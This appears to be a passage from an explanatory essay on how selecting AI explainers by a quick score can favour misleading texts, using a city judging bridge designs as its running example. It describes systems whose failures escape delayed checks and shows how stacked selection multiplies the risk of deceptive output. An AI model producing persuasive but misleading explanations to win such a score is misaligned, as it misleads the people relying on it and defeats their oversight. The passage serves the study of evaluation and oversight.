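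Delayed checks come closest to measuring what the city wants. The city could test the engineer on a different bridge three months later, when she has forgotten the explainer's phrasing, or measure the sway of the finished bridge. The delay also limits optimization. If a developer gets results once a year and picks the best of ten systems, each selection produces a divergence of only 1.4, whereas a simulator could score thousands of drafts in an afternoon.

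Selection still favours systems whose failures take longer to appear than the check allows, or never appear at all. If an explainer persuades the city to reject a good design, nobody builds the bridge, so nobody discovers the mistake. Serious failures are also rare. After 100 bridges without one, the failure rate could still be 3%. And developers won't wait a year for every decision, so they will choose systems by a quick score in the meantime. The delayed results would be most useful for calibrating that score, as in the method of Khalaf and colleagues, and for showing developers when to stop selecting on it.

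The effects of selection at different stages multiply. If developers choose the best of 20 systems and the city then takes the best of 16 drafts, a misleading text can become up to 320 times as likely as it was on average across the original systems. With p = 0.0001, that is a risk of up to 3.2%. If the developers had also used the same score to choose among ten prompts for each system, the risk would be up to 32%. The city would see only the 16 drafts. To know how heavily its score had been optimized, it would need a record of every choice anyone made using that score, including the systems the developers rejected.
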